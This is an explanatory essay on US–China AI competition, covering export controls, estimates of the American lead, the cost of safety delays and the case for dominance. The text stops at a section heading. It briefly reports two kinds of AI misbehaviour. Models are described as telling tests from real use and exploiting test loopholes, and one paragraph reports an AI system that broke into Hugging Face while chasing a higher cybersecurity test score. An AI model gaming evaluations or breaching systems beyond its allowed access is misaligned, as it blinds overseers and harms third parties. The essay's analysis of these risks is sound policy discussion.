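# US–China competition in AI and the case for and against cooperation on AI safety

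## What is the dispute over AI competition and cooperation about?

The United States and China build the world's most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and each government regards AI as decisive in its rivalry with the other. Both countries also face dangers from AI that neither can keep outside its borders. The dispute is about how the United States should respond. Some officials and analysts want it to put protecting its lead ahead of agreements with China. Others want the two governments to reduce the dangers together while their companies keep competing. The question became practical in 2026, when the two presidents agreed to hold government talks on AI, which Washington calls the Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue.

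### The technology

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It can write text, answer scientific questions, produce computer code and carry out tasks on a computer, whereas older AI systems mostly did one job each. Engineers build a large network of connected units, which learns these abilities from enormous quantities of text, images and other data rather than from written instructions. Whenever the network makes a mistake, an algorithm slightly adjusts the strengths of its connections, which are called the model's weights. When this process ends, the weights are a file of numbers, and anyone with the file and enough suitable chips can run the model.

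The adjusting is called training, and it accounts for much of the cost. The main stage of training lasts weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review to which more than 100 experts contributed. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. After training, the model is run each time someone asks it a question or sets it a task. One answer costs very little by comparison, but a company with millions of users needs a great many chips just to run its models, and newer models use more processing power per answer because they work through intermediate steps first.

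Training and running AI models requires processing power, usually called compute. The US government tries to limit China's supply through export controls, which restrict the chips, chipmaking tools and remote computing services that Chinese customers may obtain. A Chinese company that is short of chips can train fewer models and serve fewer users.

A developer can keep a model's weights on its own machines and sell access over the internet, or it can publish them for anyone to download and run. Models with published weights are called open-weight or, more loosely, "open source". Publishing the weights gives researchers and small companies cheap access to strong models. But Bengio and colleagues point out that developers cannot recall an open-weight model, and that users can remove its safeguards more easily and run it where nobody monitors them. A rule about who may use a model therefore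 has little effect once its weights are public.

### The governments and the companies

Private companies build the frontier models in both countries. The leading American companies are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which make the Claude, GPT and Gemini models respectively. All three keep the weights of their strongest models private. The Chinese companies mentioned most often are DeepSeek, Alibaba (which makes Qwen), Moonshot (Kimi), MiniMax and Z.AI (GLM). Most of their best-known models have been open-weight. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution commentary, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) explain this as a way to embed Chinese models widely in technical infrastructure at home and abroad.

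Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has been the main American voice in the talks with China. Each government also has power over its own companies. China requires AI models to be registered and tested, which Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, describes as part of the most extensive AI regulation in the world. American rules are looser, but the US government can act abruptly. MacCarthy and Schonander recount that in June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and the more capable Mythos 5. In response, Anthropic withdrew Fable from public use altogether until the government lifted the restriction on it.

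### Three risks under one name

"AI safety" can mean different things. China's early AI regulations, for instance, dealt with how AI creates and spreads information online, and Sheehan writes that their purpose was to protect the state's existing information controls. In discussions between the US and Chinese governments, it refers mainly to the dangers of misuse by third parties, loss of control, and military accidents or escalation.

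Misuse by third parties means that criminals, terrorists or other outsiders use a capable model to do harm, above all through cyberattacks or biological weapons. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would keep a new model, Claude Mythos, from the public because the model had uncovered previously unknown software flaws. This announcement gave momentum to the push for government talks, and MacCarthy and Schonander call it the turning point. The evidence on biological weapons is less direct. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons.

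Kyle Chan, a specialist on Chinese technology, argues in the interview *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?* (Hass and Chan) that both countries are potential targets. He also warns of "safety arbitrage", in which attackers look for the least restrictive model that either country offers. Officials usually leave state-backed attackers out of their descriptions of this risk. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reported that in May 2026 the two delegations were discussing how to keep powerful models from "non-state" bad actors. However, Bengio and colleagues list state-associated attackers alongside criminal groups among those who already use AI in their operations, and an arrangement against criminals would not cover the two governments' own hackers.

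Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developers' intentions in ways they cannot stop, which can happen without a malicious user. According to Sheehan, even the leading scientists in both countries do not know how to keep AI safe as it grows more powerful. Developers test their models before release, but models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use and to find loopholes in the test, so Bengio and colleagues warn that a dangerous ability could go undetected. The risk is harder to document than misuse. Cyberattacks are recorded in police files and security reports, while the case for a future loss of control rests largely on laboratory studies and theoretical argument.

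The United States and China endanger each other through the risk of military accidents and escalation. A commander might act on an AI system's mistaken assessment before anyone has checked it, and a crisis could turn into a war that neither government chose. Chan fears that each side will feel pressure to put AI into military operations quickly, at the expense of precautions and human oversight. In 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2026, Bessent said that President Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

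How the two governments can cooperate depends on the danger they are addressing. Both want the same outcome against a terrorist group, and either would lose little by warning the other. They share an interest in preventing a loss of control over AI only if both take that danger seriously, and prevention might include slowing development, which both would consider a loss. Chan expects neither to accept binding limits on military AI at this stage. MacCarthy and Schonander suggest that the nuclear declaration was easier because each government thought the restraint wise for its own reasons and would have kept to it whatever the other did.

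### Forms of cooperation

A safety agreement, in the broad sense, is any arrangement between the two states that aims to reduce AI risks. The table lists the forms of agreement from least to most demanding. Verification, in the last row, means ways for one state to check another's compliance without relying on its word.

| Form | What the two governments do | What it costs them |
|---|---|---|
| Talks | Explain to each other how they see the risks and what they are doing about them | Officials' time and some political exposure |
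| Incident channel | Keep a direct line on which one can warn the other of a serious AI incident | Some secrecy in an emergency |
| Exchange of testing methods | Share techniques for finding dangerous abilities in models | Some technical knowledge |
| Matching national rules | Adopt similar safety rules, each under its own law | Some freedom in domestic policy |
| Verified limits | Restrict what their developers may build, and allow verification | Some capability and some secrecy |

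People can accept some items on this list and reject others. For example, in September 2025 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI, a speech that Yaqi Li cites in China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*. But a year later the Trump administration, in which he served, set up a dialogue with China. Talks can also take place without governments. Li describes a series between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University in Beijing that began in 2019, has held twelve rounds and has produced a shared glossary of AI terms.

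Bessent supports an incident channel but opposes offering China chips in exchange. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he kept export controls out of the discussion when he proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in September 2026. In a November speech, he also endorsed sharing good practice in testing models before release, but he did not commit to limiting the pace of development, according to The Yeshiva World's *NO ILLUSIONS*.

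Some supporters of exchanging testing methods want to go no further for now. MacCarthy and Schonander want technical experts from the two governments to meet regularly and compare how they assess and reduce specific risks. They reject the goal of a binding treaty, or even of shared norms. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, another Washington think tank, favours joint research, incident reporting and red-team testing, in which testers attack a model to expose its failures. Castro wrote in China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, that this "does not mean shared rules or harmonized laws".

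Such exchanges are difficult because a method for detecting a dangerous ability can come close to instructions for building it. Sheehan's rule of thumb is that Americans should probably want even an adversary to adopt a technique that makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. He calls the general approach "AI safety in parallel". Each country makes its own AI safer for its own reasons and tells the other something about how it does so, with binding commitments as a possible bonus.

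Chan supports cooperation up to the level of common guidelines. The two governments would agree on which uses count as high-risk and on what frontier models should refuse to help with in cyber, chemical and biological matters, so that attackers could not simply switch to a more permissive model. The guidelines would be non-binding, and Chan presents them as compatible with vigorous competition. A proposal by the industry analyst Paul Triolo fits less neatly into the table because it goes further than an incident channel but stops short of a verified limit. He wants a crisis-management mechanism in which the governments also define red lines, for example around AI-enabled cyber operations and autonomous military escalation.

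A person's attitude to China is a poor guide to which forms of cooperation they will accept. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants tighter export controls to keep the American lead as large as possible. He also wants safety agreements that would constrain China's development of AI and place "modest constraints" on American capabilities. MacCarthy and Schonander favour a friendlier process than McGuire does but would seek much less from it.

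### The two positions and the copying claims

Supporters of the dominance-first position think that keeping or widening the American lead should take priority over agreements with China. They believe the leader in AI will hold a decisive economic and military advantage, and they doubt that China would honour an agreement that weakened its position. Bessent said in September 2026 that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away on AI, according to *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI Race* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026).

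Supporters of safety agreements point out that an AI disaster in one country can harm the other, so neither can protect itself through its own precautions alone. They add that leaders who know nothing about a rival's safeguards will assume there are none and rush their own developers. Most supporters expect the competition to continue and want to make it less dangerous.

US officials accuse Chinese developers of copying American models through industrial-scale distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. If distillation works well, export controls on chips protect the American lead less than their advocates hope. A supporter of dominance can conclude that the United States must close this route too, while a supporter of agreements can conclude that the lead is too fragile to serve as a safety policy. Bengio and colleagues note that distillation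 cannot push the frontier forward by itself, because it needs an existing model to imitate. American officials who believe that Chinese companies copy models without permission will also ask for more proof before they rely on a Chinese promise about safety.

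## How large is the American lead, and how much delay could it absorb?

In late 2026, most estimates put the best Chinese models two to eight months behind the best American ones. The range is wide because researchers test different abilities, count different models and measure the gap from different dates. Their choices matter for the safety debate because a six-week delay would use up most of a two-month lead but little of an eight-month one.

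### How far behind are Chinese models?

Researchers usually measure the gap as the time between an American model first reaching a given score on a capability index and a Chinese model matching it. The index combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that American companies had built every model at the frontier of its index since 2023. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months.

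Estimates of the American lead in months look more exact than the scores behind them. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, released in September 2025, scored 145.3 on Epoch's index, just under the 146.8 of OpenAI's o3 from that April. But the margin of error for Qwen3-Max runs from 139.8 to 153.2, a range that extends from below the score of o3-mini, a small OpenAI model from January, to above that of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August.

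One of the larger estimates of the American lead comes from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), which evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and placed it about eight months behind the frontier, roughly level with GPT-5. DeepSeek's own results had suggested a gap of about two months.

The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement. On a public mathematics benchmark, DeepSeek's model scored 97 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100. On a private CAISI test of rewriting software tools in another programming language, DeepSeek's model scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Developers can tune a model to public tests, and the questions can end up in its training data. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks, found that open-weight models in general were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months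 behind on private ones.

CAISI works for one of the two competitors, but it chose its tests before it saw the results and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. To combine the tests, it gave each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumed that a model solves a task with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). On CAISI's reporting scale, an extra 200 points triples the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so the American model's odds on any given task were about twelve times as high. If DeepSeek's model solved a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93 percent of the time.

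That same April, Stanford University's annual AI Index reported that the performance gap between the two countries' top models had largely closed, according to Caixin Global (2026). A small difference in scores can still take months to make up. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, scored older models on tests suited to their time, giving OpenAI's GPT-4o 95.5 points and DeepSeek V3 94.1. GPT-4o had come out in May 2024, seven months before DeepSeek V3.

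Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced in July 2026, shows how much the size of the American lead depends on the ability being tested. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 ranked above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in the text ranking run by Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. K3 also cost 40 percent less. On the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 but beat Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's stronger model, on only 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026).

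A week later the British and American testing institutes released *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Their tests included ExploitBench, in which a model has to turn a software flaw into a working attack. K3's overall score was 32.2 percent, against an average of 76.2 percent for top American models, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). A model can give answers that people like and still do badly at the long technical tasks that worry security officials.

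Moonshot's next model, K3.1 Pro, did much better. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it roughly matched a model Anthropic had released in June in tests on three simulated computer networks. The institute had estimated in July that open-weight models were four to seven months behind on cyberattack tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It now thinks this narrower gap has broadly held.

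*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the smallest recent estimate. For each major open-weight model, Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first matched its score to when the open-weight model became downloadable. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days, because 29 more days had passed without a better open-weight model. A gap measured on release day is therefore the smallest it will be until the follower's next release.

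Raschka compared open-weight models with closed ones. This comparison is a useful but rough guide to the gap between China and the United States, because some Chinese models, such as Qwen3-Max, are closed and some American models are open-weight. The strongest American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so China leads among models that anyone can download. Epoch AI estimates that the gap between open-weight and closed models has averaged four months since January 2026.

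Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reached a similar figure, 4.4 months, by a different method. It used data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. Mozilla found that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models. A lag of 4.4 months therefore means the best closed model can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open model can (2 to the power 4.4/5.5). The length doubles faster for open models, every 3.9 months, so by this measure they have been catching up.

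### What the estimates leave out

All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The true lead therefore also depends on how long companies in each country keep their models private before release. If the public lead is three months, and the American company kept its model private for three months and the Chinese company for one, the true lead is five months. Companies do hold models back, as Anthropic did when it decided in April 2026 to keep Claude Mythos from the public, but outsiders rarely know for how long in either country.

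Each month of lead also means a larger gap in capability than it used to. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two years before. A seven-month lead therefore gives an American company almost twice the capability advantage it did before the acceleration. By the same reasoning, a Chinese company that stays seven months behind must be improving almost twice as fast as before.

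An index also doesn't measure who can afford to use a model, or how widely. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. A company that wants to automate routine office work may be better off with a cheap model from a few months ago. A military planner or a researcher trying to automate AI development has more reason to pay for a frontier model.

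### How do export controls protect the lead?

American companies have far more computing power than their Chinese rivals. A Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 put 74 percent of the world's high-end AI compute in the United States and 14 percent in China, a ratio of about five to one. These figures are based on where the chips are located, and their users may be in another country. Such counts can also miss smuggled chips and secret facilities, and they do not distinguish chips used to train new models from those used to serve customers.

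Estimates for individual models also suggest an American lead. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about four times as much computation to train GPT-5 as Alibaba used for Qwen3-Max, and about 16 times as much as Moonshot used for Kimi K2 Thinking. Epoch labels its figures for GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max speculative because outsiders have to infer them.

The US government uses export controls to preserve this imbalance. In October 2022 it barred sales to China of the best AI chips, most of which the American company Nvidia designs. Nvidia responded with weaker versions for the Chinese market, and the government has since revised the limit on which chips can be sold several times. The most advanced chip it now licenses for China is the H200, which President Trump cleared for sale in December 2025. The H200 belongs to the generation before Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A Chinese developer can train a strong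 model on H200s, but needs more chips and electricity than an American rival with newer hardware.

Other controls cover the machines that make chips. The finest circuits require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells, and the Dutch government has not allowed it to sell them to China. China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, partly makes up for this by repeating the printing steps on older machines, but this method costs more and spoils more chips.

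One of the two main ways Chinese companies have got around the chip rules was to rent computing power in other countries, where data centres could legally own chips that their Chinese customers could not import. In November 2026 the US government extended the controls to rented overseas computing. Models take months to train, so the gaps measured in late 2026 can reflect little of this change's effect.

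The other way is smuggling. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because outsiders know little about the trade, but prosecutors have confirmed that it is substantial. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced a case involving at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips.

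### Do the controls work?

Some of the best evidence that export controls constrain Chinese AI companies comes from DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips rather than money. Chinese manufacturers have not made up the shortfall. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official who favours tighter controls, estimated in December 2025 that Huawei's AI chips for that year would supply about 5 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia's. He expected the share to fall as Nvidia's chips improved.

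But the chip shortage has not held Chinese models back as much as the compute figures might suggest. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145 on Epoch's index, while the original GPT-4 of March 2023 scored 126, despite being trained with about five times as much computation. Developers everywhere have learned to get more from each chip, and the shortage gave Chinese companies an extra reason to do so. DW (2026) reports that they responded to the chip curbs with dozens of open-source models built on "good enough" technology, and that China's lag shrank from as much as five years to a few months. Training on the outputs of American models may also have reduced the computation they needed.

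There is also evidence that the controls speed up Chinese substitutes. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called them a failure in May 2025, saying that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to 50 percent in four years and that the restrictions had given local rivals energy and government support. Huang had an interest in selling more chips, but Beijing's conduct lends his argument some weight. During 2025 Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with US rules, and steered them towards domestic suppliers.

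It is hard to say how much of this the controls caused. China had made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal by 2015, years before the first ban on AI chips, and would have subsidised its chipmakers anyway. The controls probably made that long-term goal urgent and guaranteed customers for chips that buyers would otherwise have rejected.

The controls can therefore slow Chinese AI developers now and strengthen Chinese chipmakers later. That trade-off is more acceptable to someone who expects AI to become decisive within a few years than to someone who expects the competition to last for decades. But slowing Chinese developers now could also weaken them later. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the long-run contest between open and closed models depends on who earns enough from AI to keep investing. If chip shortages cost Chinese companies customers this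 year, they will have less money for next year's models.

### What would a six-week delay cost?

Opponents of slowing down argue that any American delay hands the lead to China. An announcement by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in November 2026 offers a test of this claim. Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to the announcement quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). The company wanted time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what its developers intend. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead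 of Chinese models.

The simplest calculation assumes that the leader makes no progress for six weeks while the follower continues at its usual pace. A seven-month lead, or about 213 days, would then shrink by 42 days, roughly a fifth. The table shows the same calculation for other estimates of the lead, using the open-weight gaps as rough substitutes for the gap with China.

| Estimate of the lead | Length | Share lost in six weeks |
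|---|---|---|
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro when its weights came out | 64 days | 66% |
| Raschka, the same model on 3 December | 93 days | 45% |
| Epoch AI, open-weight models since January 2026 | 4 months | 34% |
| Epoch AI, Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months | 20% |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months | 17% |

Even the smallest of these leads would survive one such delay, but probably not two. The table also overstates how much of its lead the United States would lose, because only Anthropic delayed its training. If a second American company were two weeks behind Anthropic and kept going, it would catch up after two weeks, and the country would lose two weeks of its lead instead of six. The country would lose the full six weeks only if every American company close to the frontier paused, or if Anthropic were at least six weeks ahead of the other American companies.

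A delay would shrink the lead by less if Chinese companies depend partly on American releases. They can study published methods, train on the outputs of American models and avoid research paths that have already failed. Suppose that half their speed comes from such help, and that the help stops during a six-week delay. They would then make three weeks' progress, and a seven-month lead would shrink by a tenth. If they depended entirely on American releases, it would not shrink at all. In practice, they could keep learning from models that are already public, so the lead would probably shrink by more than this in either case.

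The effect of a delay also depends on what the leader stops doing. A company that kept training models but stopped releasing them would deny rivals the help they get from its releases without slowing itself. Its real lead would grow, though it would seem to shrink because outsiders could see only its older models. But many advocates of a slowdown want to slow the development of dangerous abilities, and stopping releases would not do that inside the company.

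The calculation becomes less certain once AI speeds up AI research. If research accelerates equally in both countries, six weeks is still a fifth of seven months, but the delay gives up more capability because each week contains more progress. If better models and more chips instead let the American company work twice as fast as its Chinese rival, a six-week pause cuts a seven-month lead to five and a half months, measured by the time the rival would need to reach the company's current level. After the restart, the lead grows by a month every month, so it returns to seven months within six weeks. Without the pause, it would have been ten months by then. The danger for the leader is that the rival automates its own research first and becomes the faster of the two, which is more likely when the lead is short.

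Anthropic continued other research while it postponed one training run. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model to estimate how long the postponement would delay dangerous capabilities. The median estimate was only two to three days, or about 1 percent of a seven-month lead, although the group thinks this is slightly too low.

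The estimate depends on the group's assumptions about how AI research will develop, and Lifland wants a much longer slowdown than Anthropic has offered. But if the estimate is even roughly right, a six-week training delay gives up little of the lead and adds little time before dangerous capabilities arrive. Anthropic could still use the six weeks to secure this model. It may not have given up even that much time, since one commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway.

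An earlier pause offers only weak evidence of how delay affects the lead. In July 2026 an AI system broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, while trying autonomously to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that the incident led OpenAI to pause its model training. In Raschka's comparison, the gap at release then fell from 95 days for Kimi K3 to 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Two releases are too few to show that the pause narrowed the gap, and the American score that K3.1 Pro matched belonged to Anthropic, not OpenAI.

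Repeated delays would use up more of the lead. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that includes a waiting period before a company may use a much stronger new model to help build the next ones. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days at first, and Anthropic will try 14. Lifland's group estimates that the longer period, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would postpone full automation of AI research by about two months and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. If Chinese companies carried on as before, the second delay would use up between half and 70 percent of a seven-month lead.

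Safety rules can also slow companies without requiring a pause, because testing and registration take time and money. Sheehan answers that China's AI companies grew despite extensive regulation. Their growth makes it hard to argue that any serious regulation would cripple American companies. It is weaker evidence about rules that would limit the pace of frontier training, because China's early rules dealt mainly with online information. Nobody knows how much faster the Chinese companies would have grown without regulation.

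Whether the American lead is long enough for a slowdown depends on how much time safety research needs. Amodei rejects a halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable, and wants to slow down while keeping export controls in place and coordinating with China. Lifland's group thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown. It is willing to start with the United States alone, and the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* considers beginning with domestic regulation before an international deal. But no published estimate gives the United States a lead of many years. If the group is right, the United States would lose its lead by slowing down for that long, unless it persuaded China to slow down too.

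## Why do some put American dominance before cooperation?

The Trump administration has put American dominance first since it published its AI strategy in July 2025. President Trump calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" at the front of the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). A year later he told reporters that whoever won the AI race was "probably going to win, period", according to GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026).

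### What do they want the lead for?

Some want American dominance as a bargaining advantage. In *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts but expects them to go best if the United States is far ahead. Amodei, its chief executive, had earlier proposed a similar strategy for autocracies in general. As Corr (2025) explains in *Amodei’s AI Plan To Democratize China*, democracies would offer autocracies a share of AI's benefits if they agreed not to attack, and would use military AI to deter those that refused.

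Others want the United States to keep its lead over China but use part of it to allow time for safety work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. According to The News International's *Is AI race with China makes safety second priority?* (2026), he said the United States could slow down only to the extent that China would not catch up.

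A third group opposes slowing down at all. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Trump dismissed the AI companies' warnings as "a hoax". David Sacks, his former AI adviser, accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies seek rules that hold back newer rivals. Sacks told companies that feared their own unreleased models to slow down on their own, so his objection is to compulsory restraint. Jensen Huang of Nvidia also calls the risks overblown, but he opposes the chip controls that most supporters of dominance want.

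Trump's position has been less absolute than his slogans suggest. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) quotes him as saying "we can put guardrails", though he gave no details and blamed "negative forces" for raising the subject.

### Could a lead of a few months become decisive?

The most ambitious argument for dominance is that the first country to build far superior AI will gain a lasting military and economic advantage. This argument was influential before Trump returned to office. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the Biden administration restricted China's access to chips partly out of concern about artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Some believed the first country to build it would dominate irreversibly.

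In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains where the military advantage might come from. He imagines a data centre that does the work of 100 million geniuses. A government could assign ten million each to military strategy, weapons research, drone manufacture and other tasks. A country three years behind, he writes, could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

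Most estimates put the American lead at two to eight months. It could grow to three years if AI took over AI research and the leader benefited first. Anthropic expects this to happen through compute. A company with more chips can run more experiments and find more ways to improve its models. As the models do more of the research themselves, each improvement helps produce the next.

Suppose a company works *s* times as fast once AI can automate its research, and its rival reaches the same point *L* months later. By then the leader will have made as much progress as it would have made in *s* × *L* months at the old pace. With a seven-month lead and a tenfold speed-up, that is 70 months of progress, or almost six years. The table shows the speed-up that would produce Amodei's three-year gap, also measured in years of progress at the old pace.

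| Lead when AI automates research | Speed-up needed for a three-year gap |
|---|---|
| 2 months | 18 times |
| 4 months | 9 times |
| 7 months | About 5 times |
| 12 months | 3 times |
| 24 months | 1.5 times |

The last two rows help explain Anthropic's policy. It wants tighter controls on chips and distillation because it thinks they could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, and with such a lead even a modest acceleration in research would open a large gap. With the lead of late 2026, research would have to speed up much more to open a similar gap. Progress on Epoch AI's capability index has so far almost doubled in speed, and Chinese companies have roughly kept pace.

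Even a huge gap may not last. If the rival also gets a tenfold speed-up, it covers those 70 months' worth of progress in seven months, so it remains seven months behind. If its speed-up is only fivefold, it needs 14 months and keeps falling further behind. A lead becomes permanent only if the rival stays slower or the leader uses the interval to do something the rival cannot reverse.

A shortage of chips could keep China's AI research slower than America's. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has nine times as much AI compute as China and argues that this will increasingly help it do research faster. But nine times the compute probably would not make research nine times as fast, because some experiments cannot begin until others have finished. Further improvements may also become harder to find, and the leader would face that difficulty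 first.

Theft could eliminate America's lead. Yusuf Mahmood, who directs AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, told a House committee in April 2026 that a government with stolen model weights could run the model immediately without paying to train it. *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (Mahmood, 2026) also repeats a claim by industry insiders that foreign governments regularly steal the weights of frontier models. Outsiders cannot easily check this claim, but if it is true, the United States cannot count on a decisive lead until its companies can protect their models, however fast their research becomes.

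The leading country would also have to turn better software into military power before its rival caught up. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks why a slightly better model should outweigh manufacturing, energy, minerals, alliances and logistics. An AI system might design a new drone in a day, but building a million of them takes factories, and China has a great many. China also has nuclear weapons, and it is unclear how a few months' lead in software would neutralise them. Bauschard also asks how China would react if the United States approached overwhelming superiority. A government that expected to become defenceless might take great risks to prevent it.

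Anthropic replies that some military abilities, most clearly cyberattacks, depend mainly on software and can reach the battlefield within weeks. If a Chinese company had built Claude Mythos first, the Chinese government would have had early access to a system that finds software flaws and combines them into attacks. A head start also helps defenders. The makers of the Firefox browser used Mythos to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. A lead of months is therefore valuable in cybersecurity, but the advantage fades as the other side repairs its software and builds similar models.

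The economic advantage depends less on being first. The US government's *AI Action Plan* web page predicts that the country with the largest "AI ecosystem" will set global standards and collect the economic benefits. But a country can have the best model and make little use of it. Anthropic accepts that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster at home and selling them cheaply abroad.

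Anthropic also rejects the idea of a race with a finish line and expects a continuing contest for advantage. This more modest view is easier to defend because it does not assume a sudden acceleration or a permanent victory. It justifies investing in the lead, but Bessent's claim that nothing else would matter if China pulled away depends on those stronger assumptions.

### Would American leadership protect freedom?

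Many supporters of dominance also believe that a world led by an authoritarian state's AI would be less free. Autocrats have always needed many people to watch and punish everyone else, and those people can refuse. Powerful AI could do the work without them, according to Anthropic. The company cites China's Xinjiang region, where security agencies have used facial recognition and biometric data to control ethnic minorities, and notes that China exports such technology to other autocracies. It also expects the countries that build the best systems to shape the rules for how others use them.

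OpenAI linked American leadership with democracy in the title of its February 2026 memo to the House committee on China, *Updated Stakes for American-Led, Democratic AI* (cited by Mahmood). The Trump administration makes a related argument about international standards. In its *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), reproduced in the AGORA policy database, it accuses Chinese companies of trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance, and it wants American diplomats to counter authoritarian influence in the bodies that set such standards.

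But an American lead would not free the people the Chinese government already represses. The surveillance in Xinjiang did not require frontier models, and a government can monitor its citizens with software that is a year out of date. A lead would do more for people outside China, by making it harder for Beijing to coerce other countries or become their main supplier of AI. How much it would protect them depends partly on whether it brings the military and economic power its supporters expect.

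Amodei acknowledges that the abilities he fears in Beijing would also be dangerous in Washington. He warns that an automated drone army could obey unlawful orders that human soldiers might refuse, and that AI could work out intimate details of every citizen's life from data already available. He wants the United States to ban fully autonomous weapons at home and to stop agencies from buying personal data in bulk. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, he thinks democracies should use AI only in ways that do not make them more like their autocratic adversaries.

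Amodei proposes to meet the danger with a coalition of democracies that would have to accept such safeguards. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment, deny them to adversaries, and defend one another against hostile AI. Other countries could join if they met the coalition's standards, and Amodei hopes the whole world eventually would. His argument supports a lead held by governments that accept limits on their own power. It offers less support for the policy of Trump, who, Garekar reports, wrote that the only safeguard the country needs is a "strong and smart (high IQ) president".

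### Does a lead buy time for safety?

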